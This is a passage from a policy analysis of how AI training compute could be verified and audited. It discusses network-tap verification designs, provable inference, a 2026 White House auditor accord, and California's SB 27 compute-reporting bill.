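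Customers also have a stake in the log, because it includes transcripts of what they ask a model. Dean and Larsen leave out transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep their data. This protects those customers but prevents the auditor from reading their conversations to check what the compute was used for.

Some technical designs would reveal less. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a setup in which devices tap a data centre's network and a separate computing environment analyses the traffic. That environment releases only a disclosure in a format both sides have agreed on. Neither side has to trust any digital part of the system, because the design repeats calculations and cross-checks the results. A cryptographic proof could eventually replace the repeated calculations.

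Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports work on proofs of this type, in which a company commits to a particular model and can then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests the proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. But they apply to running a model, so they wouldn't establish how many operations it took to train.

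How much intrusion is reasonable depends on what the threshold triggers. Koopmanschap and Barten's regime for monitored sites includes cameras, permanent access for inspectors and the power to shut a facility down. That might be the minimum for a treaty between rival states, but it would be excessive for a disclosure law like SB 53. A domestic regulator could ask everyone near the threshold for cloud bills and chip counts, and open the detailed logs only when the figures conflict. For treaties, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that equipment doesn't have to be tamper-proof if inspectors can detect attempts to tamper with it.

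### Auditors under the White House accord, and California's SB 27

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and adopt minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

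It isn't yet clear what the auditors will examine. The published commitments concern model safety and the companies' controls, and none of them mentions training compute. An auditor could therefore do everything the accord requires without checking any compute totals. The auditors also have no deadline. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

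On 7 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Rob Bonta among its sponsors. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the bill would require large frontier developers to publish monthly figures, subject to independent verification, for how they divide their compute among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. These categories are close to Dean and Larsen's.

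The bill would also let the state's emergency office limit the compute that companies use to build more capable systems, require them to use a minimum share of compute for reducing risks, and delay their internal use of models that automate AI research. The office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

Monthly reports would give California its first regular, checked information about how AI companies use their compute. But if SB 27 keeps SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer, a company that wrongly counted its largest model as below 10^26 operations would never send the state a report to verify. To prevent this, the state could require a simpler report, with chip counts and total chip-hours, from every AI company above the revenue threshold, even if the company counts all its models as below 10^26 operations.
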